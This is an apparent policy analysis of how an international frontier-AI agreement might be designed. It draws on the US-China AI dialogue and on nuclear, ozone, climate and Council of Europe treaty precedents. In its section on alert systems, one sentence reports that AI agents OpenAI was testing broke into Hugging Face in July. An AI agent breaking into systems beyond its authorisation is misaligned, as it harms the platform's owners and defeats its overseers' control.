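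The Beijing summit in May had a similar problem. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts and found that both claimed stability but meant different things by it. Such ambiguity may be useful in a summit statement, but it could be dangerous in an alert system, because one government might expect a warning that the other thinks it has no duty to give.

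Nobody outside the two governments seems to know what would trigger an alert. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which types of incident would require an alert or what an alert would contain. For example, the published commitments do not settle whether Washington would have had to alert Beijing in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

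The Tribune contrasts this with the Moscow-Washington hotline of 1963, which it says worked because both sides understood what a nuclear incident was. The criticism of the AI channel is fair, but the hotline's rules were less settled than the comparison suggests. The two superpowers agreed on the line in June 1963 and did not write down a duty to report accidents until September 1971. The 1971 agreement required immediate notice of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could risk war. States can therefore set up a channel before they agree on what must be reported, but eight years would be a long wait for AI.

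### What happened in Shenzhen

Bessent raised expectations for the November meeting in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). According to the Chinese account, Trump also called for cooperation on super intelligence, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that the account describes no specific safety mechanism.

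It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session in November. The Korea Times had suggested beforehand that the promised "exchange" might just be the leaders' meeting. If so, the governments met their deadline without convening their specialists.

On 20 November, Bessent said in a television interview with CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This was the most concrete result, but the American broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included it.

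Without a written text, each army can choose the version of the agreement it prefers. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes Bessent referring first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and later to launching a "major military operation". An AI system that chose a single target during a battle would break the first version but might not break the other two. Involving a human could also mean anything from asking one to approve each strike to having one start the operation.

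In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was narrow, but both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting, so each could later show what the other had accepted.

| Subject | American source | Chinese source |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | White House fact sheet, September | Xinhua, September |
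| Channel for incidents | White House fact sheet, September | Xinhua, September |
| Sharing practices for testing models | Bessent's speech, 10 November, as an expectation | None found |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's interview, 20 November | None found; Xi spoke only of human control of AI in general |

A designer can rely on the first two rows as a starting point for talks. The governments might be willing to put something in writing on the subjects in the other two rows.

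### What the two presidents say they want

Trump has called AI "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it", VOA reported. In Shenzhen, he rejected any globalist regulation of AI. During the same visit, according to Reuters, he said that he and Xi had agreed AI guardrails were good. These last two statements are compatible if he objects to rules from an international body but not to an understanding between two leaders. Of the four procedures, a small-group start is probably the only one that fits his stated position.

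Judging by his public statements, the guardrails Trump has in mind are more likely to be warnings and human control than a limit on training. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China's position was the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. After the summit, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was not looking to open US technology to China.

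Xi sounds more open to an agreement. In Shenzhen he said the two countries should coordinate to prevent AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control (Reuters, *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan*, 2026). In July he had called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes. At the 2024 Geneva dialogue, the Chinese side said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. None of this commits China to slow its own developers. In the Tribune's view, Beijing takes the high ground in its rhetoric while "conceding nothing on capability".

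The same dispute over hardware recurs in all these meetings. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The leaders still met and got on well, but China had threatened countermeasures, and the trade truce runs only until January. Bessent argues that competition need not affect the military understanding. That is plausible for a promise that doesn't require either side to give up its lead, but much less plausible for a training limit.

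### The test ban: three powers, then everyone who wanted to join

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in Geneva in October 1958. The talks stalled over inspections. Instruments could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites on Soviet territory. By early 1963 the Soviet Union had offered two or three visits a year, and the United States had reduced its demand to seven.

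That summer the three powers left out underground tests and kept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor without entering the other's territory. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the negotiators initialled the Partial Test Ban Treaty ten days later. The three foreign ministers signed it on 5 August and opened it to other states on 8 August. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October. More than 100 states signed within months. The ten days in Moscow followed nearly five years of argument about what each side could verify.

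France and China refused to join the treaty, but neither could block it. France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974. China called the treaty a fraud meant to protect the three powers' nuclear monopoly. It exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and continued atmospheric tests until 1980.

Whether that made the treaty a failure depends on its aim. The three founders had carried out nearly all the atmospheric tests, so radioactive fallout dropped sharply even though France and China did not join. President Kennedy had also hoped that a ban would hinder China's development of a bomb, and China's participation was critical for that purpose.

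Leaving out underground tests also allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to keep testing, and each carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. An AI agreement could make a similar compromise by limiting the construction of very large data centres, which satellites can see, but not what companies compute inside them, so the parties would not need inspectors. But developers would put more effort into better algorithms and their existing data centres, and the most dangerous work might continue there.

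The treaty accommodated disputed governments by naming three depositaries, in Washington, London and Moscow, so that a government could sign in a capital that recognised it. East Germany signed in Moscow and the government in Taiwan signed in Washington. A frontier AI treaty with separate American and Chinese depositaries might let Taiwan take part without going through the UN Secretary-General. But Beijing, which was outside the 1963 talks, would be a founder of the AI treaty and could refuse this arrangement.

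The treaty's three founders kept more control than the states that joined later. An amendment needs a majority of all the parties, including all three founders, so each founder has a veto. In January 1991, many parties wanted to extend the ban to underground tests, but the United States and Britain opposed the amendment and it failed. Founders of an AI agreement would probably want the same veto, and other states would have reason to check for one before they join.

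### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: two drafts that others changed

The United States and the Soviet Union shared more of the drafting of their next big nuclear treaty. They co-chaired a disarmament committee in Geneva that nominally had 18 members, though France never took its seat. In 1965 each submitted its own draft of a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They disagreed mainly over whether NATO could share control of such weapons with West Germany. They worked out a compromise mostly in private and on 24 August 1967 submitted separate drafts with identical wording. The article on inspections was blank because they had not yet agreed on it.

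The other members, and later the General Assembly, then worked on the text for about ten months:

| Subject | Matching drafts, August 1967 | Final text, June 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Left blank | International safeguards for states without nuclear weapons |
| Disarmament | An aim in the preamble | A duty to pursue negotiations in good faith |
| Peaceful nuclear energy | A right to develop it | Also a duty on states able to help others to do so |
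| Duration | Unlimited | 25 years, after which the parties would decide on an extension |

Mexico pushed hard to move disarmament into the body of the treaty, and Italy wanted a limited duration. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. It opened for signature on 1 July and entered into force in March 1970.

The superpowers accepted these changes because the treaty needed countries such as West Germany, Italy, Japan and Sweden, which could have built nuclear weapons themselves and had a reason to refuse to join. These countries did not get everything they wanted, because the central bargain stayed as Washington and Moscow had written it. Five countries could keep their nuclear weapons, while everyone else promised not to acquire any.

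India took part in the drafting and then refused to join. Israel and Pakistan also refused, and all three later had nuclear weapons. France and China stayed out until 1992. Letting other states amend the text therefore brought in many, but not all, of the countries the treaty needed.

The countries best placed to demand changes to an AI agreement would be those that make chips or chipmaking equipment, and perhaps those with large markets. Other countries would have to rely on their combined votes in the General Assembly, or on the founders' wish to look fair.

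### Starting without the United States and China

A small group can also leave out both leading AI states. On 21 September 2026, during the opening week of the UN General Assembly, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, according to the Tribune. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, possibly because it counts each leader as a country.

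The declaration asks companies to publish safety protocols, with mandatory testing and outside review. It asks governments to develop common standards and report serious incidents to each other. It also asks the UN to consider a body, loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could set standards, verify compliance and call states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

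The signatories can do much of this among themselves. They can recognise each other's tests, pool their incident reports and require tests for models sold in their markets. The EU's participation helps, because few AI companies would want to give up its market. But Japan and South Korea, two of the five main supplier states, did not sign, and neither did Britain or India. The group also has little frontier computing to limit.

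Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a research and advocacy group, welcomed such calls but wanted practical measures. His list includes licensing, liability for companies and executives, a halt to the development of AI that improves itself, and exclusion from national markets for companies that fail basic safety requirements. Any government could start on most of these without waiting for a treaty, but a country without frontier developers would have little self-improving AI development to halt.

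President Macron's Paris Call for AI Security proposes a condition on market access, which gives it more leverage than a plain declaration, provided enough large markets apply the condition together. The condition works best on companies that want to sell abroad. A military laboratory, or a company that uses its best models only internally, would lose much less from being shut out of those markets.

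A research proposal for a binding agreement among middle powers would try to prevent anyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence. It does not assume that the United States or China would cooperate at the start. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a country kept pursuing superintelligence, members would move on to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and eventually economic isolation.

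The argument for such a plan is that middle powers have few good alternatives. They can't afford to win the race themselves. If they ally with a superpower, they have to hope it keeps its systems under control and still respects their sovereignty once it has an overwhelming advantage. A government that takes both dangers seriously might accept large economic losses to avoid them.

The plan's main weakness is that the chip suppliers, who have its strongest means of pressure, are unlikely to use it against the United States. They could put more pressure on China, but restraining China alone would leave the American companies free. Retaliation could also start a trade war before enough members had joined to make the penalties effective.

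The two leaders are also building their own groups. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July, according to Asia Times (2026). The United States leads Pax Silica, an initiative on technology and supply chains that India has joined. A middle-power coalition would have to recruit from governments that already receive something from China or the United States.

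These coalitions are still worth having. A group without the leaders can agree on a testing standard and try it out, so its members will have a tested text to offer if Washington and Beijing ever open their talks.

### Would two powers write everyone's rules?

The Tribune's main complaint about the US-China track is that the two powers have "built a private room for themselves". It warns that a dialogue about stability between them could turn into an attempt to set rules for everyone else. By the time other states saw a text, the US and China might have settled what counts as an incident or a dangerous capability, and both would resist reopening a hard-won compromise.

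China is sensitive to this charge. When Trump called his October 2025 meeting with Xi a "G-2", the Chinese foreign ministry welcomed the idea of working together but said China would uphold multilateralism with other countries, according to The Telegraph India's *China welcomes Trump's 'G-2' remark*. Beijing would find it awkward to present a finished bilateral text to governments it has been courting as partners.

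Supporters of a small start can reply that the first talks don't have to cover much. An alert channel between two governments imposes no duty on Kenya or India, and both countries are safer if it prevents a war. The same is true of a promise by the two armies to keep humans in charge of their weapons. Other governments don't need a vote on these measures, although they could reasonably ask to receive warnings that concern them.

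The reply is less convincing for a training limit. If the leaders set the cap at the level they have already reached, they freeze their advantage over everyone below it. If they enforce it by denying chips to others, they govern countries that had no part in the decision. Promising to open the talks later doesn't solve this, because the promise could mean letting other states change the text or only letting them sign it. The test ban opened to other states three days after its founders signed it, but only on the founders' terms. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took another ten months after the matching drafts, and other states used that time to change it.

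Ten months seems acceptable for an AI agreement that needs the chip suppliers anyway. Washington and Beijing could first settle the few points on which each has a veto, such as the level of the cap and how to check it. They could then bring in the suppliers and some of the signatories of the September declaration while the rest of the text was still in draft. For this to work, the two governments would have to say from the beginning which clauses others may change, and those would have to include some worth changing.

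## Setting the terms for entry into force and for states that join later

After the founders of a treaty have let other states change the text, they still have to decide when it will take effect and what to do about states that stay outside. A holdout that lost its veto over the text can still block the treaty if it can't enter into force without that state's ratification.

### How a lost veto returns

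In 1996 the General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty over India's objection. But the treaty could not enter into force until 44 named states had ratified it, and India was one of them, so India regained a veto. Indian diplomats had opposed this clause because they did not want other countries to make the treaty depend on India's consent.

Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force, although almost 180 states have ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

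Britain, China and Russia had a reason to want the clause, even if it looks foolish now. They did not want to give up testing for good while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. The United States and China could reasonably ask for the same assurance about each other before accepting a training limit. So designers should keep a veto over entry into force, but only for states whose absence would make the others unwilling to join.

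### Four ways to write the condition

| Condition | Example | Who can hold up the treaty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number of ratifications | Mine Ban Convention: 40 | No single state | The treaty may start without the states that matter |
| Named states | Test-ban treaty: 44 states | Each named state | One government can refuse indefinitely |
| A share of the regulated activity | Rare on its own | Any state or group that holds too much of the activity | Everyone has to accept the measurement |
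| A combination | Montreal Protocol: 11 ratifications and two-thirds of consumption | Anyone who can defeat either part | Each added part is another way to block |

Requiring only a set number of ratifications for entry into force suits a testing standard, because any willing state can take the place of an unwilling one. It is a poor fit for a training limit, because forty countries without a single large data centre could bring the limit into force without restraining anyone.

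Requiring ratification by named states can work if the list is short and every state on it wants the treaty. The 1963 test ban needed ratification by its three original parties, and all three ratified within about two months of signing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by the same three governments plus 40 other states, and it entered into force less than two years after opening for signature.

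Drafters can also let states waive a requirement that particular countries join first. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, was to take effect only when every country in the region had joined and several outside powers had accepted its protocols. But each state could waive those conditions for itself when it ratified. Most did, so the treaty was in force among them by 1969, decades before Argentina, Brazil and Cuba became full parties. For a limit on AI training, such a waiver would let willing states start without China or the United States, while each of those two could still refuse to be bound until the other joined.

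The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, could enter into force only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of those chemicals in 1986. Any group of states with more than a third of consumption could therefore have delayed its entry into force. The United States had wanted a 90% threshold, which would have let any single state with more than a tenth of consumption block it. The protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, the earliest date its text allowed.

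The Paris Agreement of 2015 could enter into force only once 55 parties producing at least 55% of greenhouse gas emissions had joined. In the official table of emissions, China had 20%, the United States 18% and Russia 7.5%. None of them could block entry into force alone, but the three together could, by a narrow margin. China and the United States joined on the same day in September 2016, so neither had to go first. The agreement took effect that November.

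The earlier Kyoto Protocol had a similar formula and nearly failed because of it. It also required 55 parties, but its 55% threshold counted only the 1990 carbon dioxide emissions of industrialised countries. The United States had about 36% of those emissions and Russia 17%. When the United States refused to ratify in 2001, the remaining countries could reach 55% only with Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, some months after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the WTO. Designers should therefore check which states could block entry into force, both before any state has decided and after the most likely holdout has refused.

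Conditions for entry into force normally apply only once. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because its parties later fall below the number it needed to start. That helped the Paris Agreement survive the American withdrawals. If an AI agreement limited training, the same default could leave China bound after the United States had left, or the reverse. The text should say that the limit is suspended if either country leaves.

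### An invented example with five states

Suppose a treaty enters into force once its parties hold a set share of the computing capacity suitable for frontier training. In this invented example, state A has 50% of that capacity, B has 25%, C and D have 10% each, and E has 5%.

If the threshold is 70%, states can block the treaty when they hold more than the other 30%. The same subtraction works for any threshold:

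| Threshold | States that can block alone | Smallest groups that can block together | Smallest groups that can bring it into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | None | A with B, C or D | A alone; or B, C and D |
| 70% | A | B with C or D | A and B; or A, C and D |
| 80% | A and B | C, D and E together | A and B with any one other |

With a 45% threshold, nobody has a veto, and B, C and D could go ahead without A because together they hold exactly 45%. But A could also meet the threshold alone, producing a treaty with one party. To prevent this, drafters who set a required share usually also require a minimum number of parties.

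With a 70% threshold, A has a veto but B does not, because A, C and D together hold exactly 70% and the treaty could bind them while B stayed outside. If A and B are rivals, A will probably wait for B to ratify first, which would give B a veto in practice.

With an 80% threshold, A and B can each block entry into force. That is the right result if the treaty limits training and would fail if either stayed out. C and D together hold 20%, so they can't block unless E joins them.

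If the treaty needs four ratifications as well as 80% of capacity, any two states can block it, because only three would remain. C and E hold 15% of capacity, yet together they could stop a treaty that A, B and D had ratified. The extra condition might be worth having if C and E make the chips, but otherwise it creates vetoes for no reason.

### When nobody can measure the share

The example assumed that everyone knows the shares. Suppose the threshold is 80% and D claims to have 30 units of capacity instead of its real 10. The total rises from 100 to 120 and the other four states appear to hold only 75%, so D can now block entry into force.

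B might instead prefer to underreport its holdings. If it reports 15 units instead of 25, the total falls to 90, and the other four appear to hold 83% of it. The treaty can then take effect without B, which would suit a government that wants its rivals to accept a limit while it continues training.

Growth in capacity can make the original figures misleading even if every state reports honestly. Suppose B triples its capacity from 25 units to 75 while the other states debate ratification and build nothing. A, C, D and E now hold half of the total capacity, but on the original figures they hold 75% and can bring a treaty with a 70% threshold into force without B.

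The Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement used fixed figures to avoid constant remeasurement. This worked because national shares of CFC use and emissions change slowly. For AI, a fixed table could be out of date before the first parliament votes, while a continuously updated measure would let a state undo the others' progress towards entry into force by building another data centre. Public estimates are also a poor starting point because they can differ more than tenfold. Negotiators would have to decide whether chips that an American company runs in another country count as American.

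For a training limit, it seems better to require ratification by the United States and China, by name, and by a modest number of other states. Diplomats may find that blunt, but it lets the treaty start without anyone having to count chips. A percentage becomes more useful once inspectors are at work. For example, the parties could review the cap when outsiders' share of computing capacity passes a certain level.

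### Bringing in the states outside

A treaty can be open to any state or only to those its members invite. Open accession is simpler, and a training limit is generally more effective with each capable state that accepts it. But if membership brings benefits such as access to chips, a government might join for the chips and ignore the limit. Negotiators can address this by making the benefits conditional on inspections. Inviting states individually allows closer screening but can take a very long time if each member makes its own demands. China, for example, negotiated for 15 years before it joined the World Trade Organization.

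Phased duties let a state join before it can meet every obligation. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries with low consumption ten more years to apply its controls. A testing standard could similarly give extra time to governments that still need to train evaluators. A grace period would be dangerous for a cap on training runs, since a fast follower could use it to build a system that the cap forbids. States that join a cap late could instead get extra time for paperwork and inspections, but would have to comply with the cap itself immediately.

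Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, states can agree to apply a treaty, or part of it, provisionally before it enters into force. The trade agreement GATT was applied provisionally from 1948 until the WTO replaced it. A state can normally end provisional application by announcing that it won't become a party, but it is bound until then. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty and never ratified it, yet in 2014 arbitrators ordered it to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, on the ground that it had been applying the treaty provisionally. Incident notification is a good candidate for provisional application, because an early warning is useful at once and places little burden on the sender.

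Reservations can also help a hesitant government to join, but they make the treaty less uniform. The Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement prohibit them. A frontier AI agreement should also prohibit reservations to a training cap, since they would defeat the cap's purpose. A reporting duty could still work with a short list of permitted exceptions for classified systems.

An agreement can also offer benefits to its members. The article *Treaty-Following AI* describes deals in which leading states promise a share of AI's future gains to allies, unaligned states or even rivals. It also notes that the leaders may stop sharing once they have what they wanted. Recipients can cheat too, by taking the chips they are given and leaving. Delivering chips or computing time in yearly instalments protects both sides somewhat, because each can stop cooperating if the other does.

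### Trade measures: from Montreal to Macron

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to make staying outside costly. Parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties, and later exports to them. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. They considered restricting products made with the chemicals but not containing them, but gave up because customs officers could not detect them. An AI agreement would have the same difficulty with goods designed with a forbidden model.

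Non-parties could avoid the bans if the parties found them to be following the same controls. Taiwan, which could not join, largely kept to the protocol's schedule to protect its exports. The same exception would be valuable in an AI agreement, both for Taiwan and for the United States. An American president who could not get 67 Senate votes for ratification could still comply and keep American companies in members' markets.

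The trade measures and the entry condition supported each other. The protocol could not take effect until its parties accounted for two-thirds of consumption, so most of the market was already covered when the bans began, and countries that stayed out had a lot to lose. Every UN member eventually joined, though payments to developing countries and the arrival of substitutes for the chemicals also helped.

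President Macron has proposed tying market access to the principles of the Paris Call, which he launched on 9 November 2026, but the proposal does not yet have the backing of such a market. The first six countries to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The leaders of Japan and Britain and the American treasury secretary took part in the launch discussion, but their countries were not among the first six. By the Bridgetown summit two weeks later, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, dpa-AFX reported.

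It is unclear whether companies or their governments would have to agree to the principles. If companies must agree, the condition would exclude few of the leading developers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have already signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). If governments must agree, American firms would lose access because of their president's position, regardless of what they did themselves.

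The principles also give officials little to check so far. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits signatories to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Until that framework exists, a company can agree to the call without changing anything. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth, Stanciuc reported. Macron has suggested that AI models should go through audits and certification before release, roughly as toys do, according to the Ukrainian outlet Focus. That would be firmer, because officials can check a certificate much more easily than a principle.

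That version would also be easier to defend under trade law. WTO rules generally forbid members to treat one country's products worse than another's, with exceptions for aims such as protecting health. In 1998, WTO judges ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not make fishing boats protect sea turtles. They objected mainly that the United States had applied the ban rigidly and had negotiated seriously with only some exporters. In 2001 they accepted a revised version that let exporting countries use comparable methods of their own. A test that every AI provider must pass, whatever its country, is more likely to survive a challenge than a ban that depends on which governments signed a declaration. Some legal doubt would remain, because companies sell most AI as a service, and services come under a separate WTO agreement with its own exceptions.

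Governments worry more about retaliation than about a lawsuit. The United States could respond with tariffs, and either it or China could withhold chips, cloud services or its best models. In December, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that both countries had restricted access to leading technologies over the past year, according to HotNews' *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA*. At the same meeting, eight European companies, including ASML and Mistral, promised to work together on computing capacity and chips. The French presidency spoke of economic gains by 2030 to 2035, so any resulting leverage would be years away.

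Under the Montreal Protocol, an importer that refused CFCs from outsiders could buy them from other parties or switch to substitutes. But if European countries shut out the leading American models, their own companies would have to work with weaker ones, and some would probably move. A threat to exclude all outside models is therefore hard to believe. A narrower condition, such as a test before a new model can operate in hospitals or power grids, would be less painful to carry out and so more credible. It might well improve testing, but it would not persuade Washington or Beijing to cap training.

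### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's binding treaty on AI provides some direct evidence of what negotiators give up to attract states and what they get in return. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law requires parties to keep AI systems consistent with all three. It would not restrict a training run, because it mostly exempts research and development and does not apply to national defence.

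The Council of Europe's members drafted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence between 2022 and 2024. According to the Council, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See and the United States took part as observers, along with the European Union, Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay. China did not take part. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, universities and industry also participated, but governments kept them out of the group that wrote the text.

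Only the 46 members had a vote. Even so, the United States and the European Commission dominated the talks, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which is based partly on interviews with participants. The negotiations began in earnest only in spring 2023, because the Commission had slowed them until it was itself authorised to negotiate.

The hardest question was whether the treaty should cover private companies. The Commission wanted it to cover them by default but let governments exempt their companies. The United States said from the beginning that it could accept binding rules only for public bodies and for companies acting on their behalf. It wanted other companies left out unless a government decided to include them. Canada, Japan and Britain supported this position.

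American negotiators were constrained at home because Congress had not decided how to regulate AI. They had no law on private companies to build on, and the Biden administration could act only within its existing powers. The Europeans could be flexible because the EU was about to adopt its own AI Act, which the convention would not weaken. Germany, France, Spain and several other countries preferred a treaty with many members to an ambitious one with few. Campaign groups objected that most of the risks come from private companies.

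The United States largely got what it wanted. Every party must apply the convention to public authorities and their contractors. A party must also address the risks from other private companies, but it can do so either by applying the convention's rules or by taking "other appropriate measures". The Commission obtained one condition, that each government must declare its choice. Hoxtell calls the outcome an opt-in, which fairly describes the convention's detailed rules, but a party that did nothing about private companies would still breach the treaty.

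Norway declared that it will apply the convention's rules to private companies, and Ukraine declared that it will take other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU declared that it will apply the principles and obligations through its AI Act. Companies seem to have understood early that the treaty would impose few obligations on them. Hoxtell notes that their attendance at plenary meetings dropped considerably after the consolidated draft of July 2023.

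On national security, the two sides' positions were reversed. The United States wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that a government such as China's could not join without accepting limits on its security services. The Commission had no authority from EU members to agree, and this time the United States gave way. The final text exempts national security activities but says they must respect international law.

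The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature on 5 September. Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, must ratify it before it can enter into force. It then takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month waiting period. Under this rule, no single state, including the United States, can block entry into force by declining to ratify.

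As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification. The signatories are the EU and 20 states, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Six of the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the text had not signed it: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had earlier approved ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian legal site Sud.ua.

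The EU counts as one of the five required ratifications but is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention still needs four more, including three from Council members. Because the EU acted for its 27 countries, those three will probably have to come from the Council's other 19 members, 15 of which have signed. If the four ratifications came before the end of December 2026, the convention would enter into force by 1 April 2027.

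The delay also keeps out countries that took no part in the negotiations, such as India or Kenya, because they can join only by invitation and only after the convention is in force. Under the convention, newcomers need the approval of the parties, meaning those that have ratified it, and at present only the EU has. LexBlog incorrectly writes that all the signatories must approve.

### What the concessions bought

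The concessions on private companies secured signatures from the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but none of the four has ratified the treaty yet. The United States signed under President Biden, and its current government, which rejects globalist regulation of AI, is unlikely to send the treaty to the Senate.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) suggests why other governments hesitate too. Signing brings them credit and requires little of them, while ratification may require a vote in parliament and new domestic rules. Once the convention is in force, a conference of the parties would also begin to interpret it and monitor how governments apply it. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio reports, calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal.

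It may be too early to call the bargain a failure. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention had the same entry rule, which required five ratifications, including three by member states. It opened for signature in November 2001 and entered into force in July 2004. The United States ratified it in 2006, almost five years after signing, and it now has about 80 parties. The AI convention is only two years old, and a later American government could still join. The concessions also did not stop Norway from accepting the stricter rules, so they weakened the convention less than a uniform exemption would have.

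American opposition can't explain the convention's slow start, because the convention can enter into force without the United States. Any four of the 15 members that have signed could bring it into force. A low threshold prevents a holdout from blocking an agreement, but the willing states still have to ratify it.

The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* treats the exemptions as a warning that later efforts at the UN may not produce a binding treaty at all. A more practical worry is that the negotiators weakened the text in exchange for American participation, which a signature could not guarantee. The American delegation could promise to sign, but not what the Senate or the next president would do. The weaker wording stayed after both had changed.

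Negotiators of a frontier AI agreement could offer such concessions only to states that ratify by a fixed date, say within three years. Everyone else would join on the stricter terms. A hesitant state would have a reason to ratify soon, and if it never did, its special terms would expire at the deadline. The deadline might discourage a government that becomes interested in the fourth year, so the parties should be able to extend it by a vote.

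## Writing the mandate

Once a designer has chosen a forum, a decision rule and terms for entry into force, other governments still have to accept these choices in the negotiating mandate. If the mandate leaves something out, delegates must settle it when they first meet, and a state that dislikes the project can use each open question to delay the talks. The UN tax committee spent most of its first session on its voting rule for this reason.

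Mandates are usually short, so a single verb can make a large difference. General Assembly Resolution 79/325, on AI, is four pages long, and the Council of Europe committee that drafted the AI convention worked from a two-page mandate.

### "Discuss", "elaborate" and "negotiate"

Under a mandate to "discuss", a government can send an expert who has no authority to agree to anything. The meeting typically ends with a chair's summary, which delegations don't need to block because they don't have to accept it. Under a mandate to "elaborate", delegates work on a text paragraph by paragraph, but whether it will be legally binding remains open. A mandate to "negotiate a legally binding instrument" settles that question, so governments have to send people who can make and accept offers.

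The verb's object matters too. In 2019 the General Assembly created a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted one five years later. The experts in Geneva will also "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, but the parties have left its legal form open. Even "negotiate" does not guarantee a treaty. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament agreed to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for nuclear weapons, leaving open whether it would cover existing stocks, and it still has not produced one.

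In Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue is a "platform to discuss international cooperation" and meets for at most two days a year. Its two co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary.

Only one provision of the resolution calls for governments to agree on anything. The co-chairs of the second dialogue, due in New York in 2027, will hold consultations on "common understandings on priority areas". These will feed into the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 set of commitments on digital technology, during the session that begins in September 2027. The Assembly may then also decide whether to continue the panel and the dialogue. None of these steps opens treaty talks, though the Assembly could open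 them at any time with a new resolution.

The Council of Europe moved from study to drafting in stages. Between 2019 and 2021, an earlier committee only examined whether a legal framework was feasible, according to the Council's *Former committees*. Its successor started in January 2022 with instructions to "elaborate an appropriate legal framework", which could include a binding instrument, according to the Council's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021). On 30 June 2022, the Committee of Ministers, the organisation's decision-making body, told it to proceed speedily with a legally binding instrument.

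A weak mandate can become a strong one if a higher body has the power to change it. But the Geneva experts report to a meeting of the parties that also works by consensus, so any state that wanted the weak wording can block a change to it.

| | Resolution 79/325 | Council of Europe committee | Bridgetown call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Discuss | Elaborate a legal framework, from June 2022 a binding one | Begin discussions, or develop a framework |
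| Who takes part | Governments and other stakeholders | Member states with a vote, others without | All UN member states, if they choose to |
| Decision rule | None for the dialogue | One vote per member, under existing rules for committees | None |
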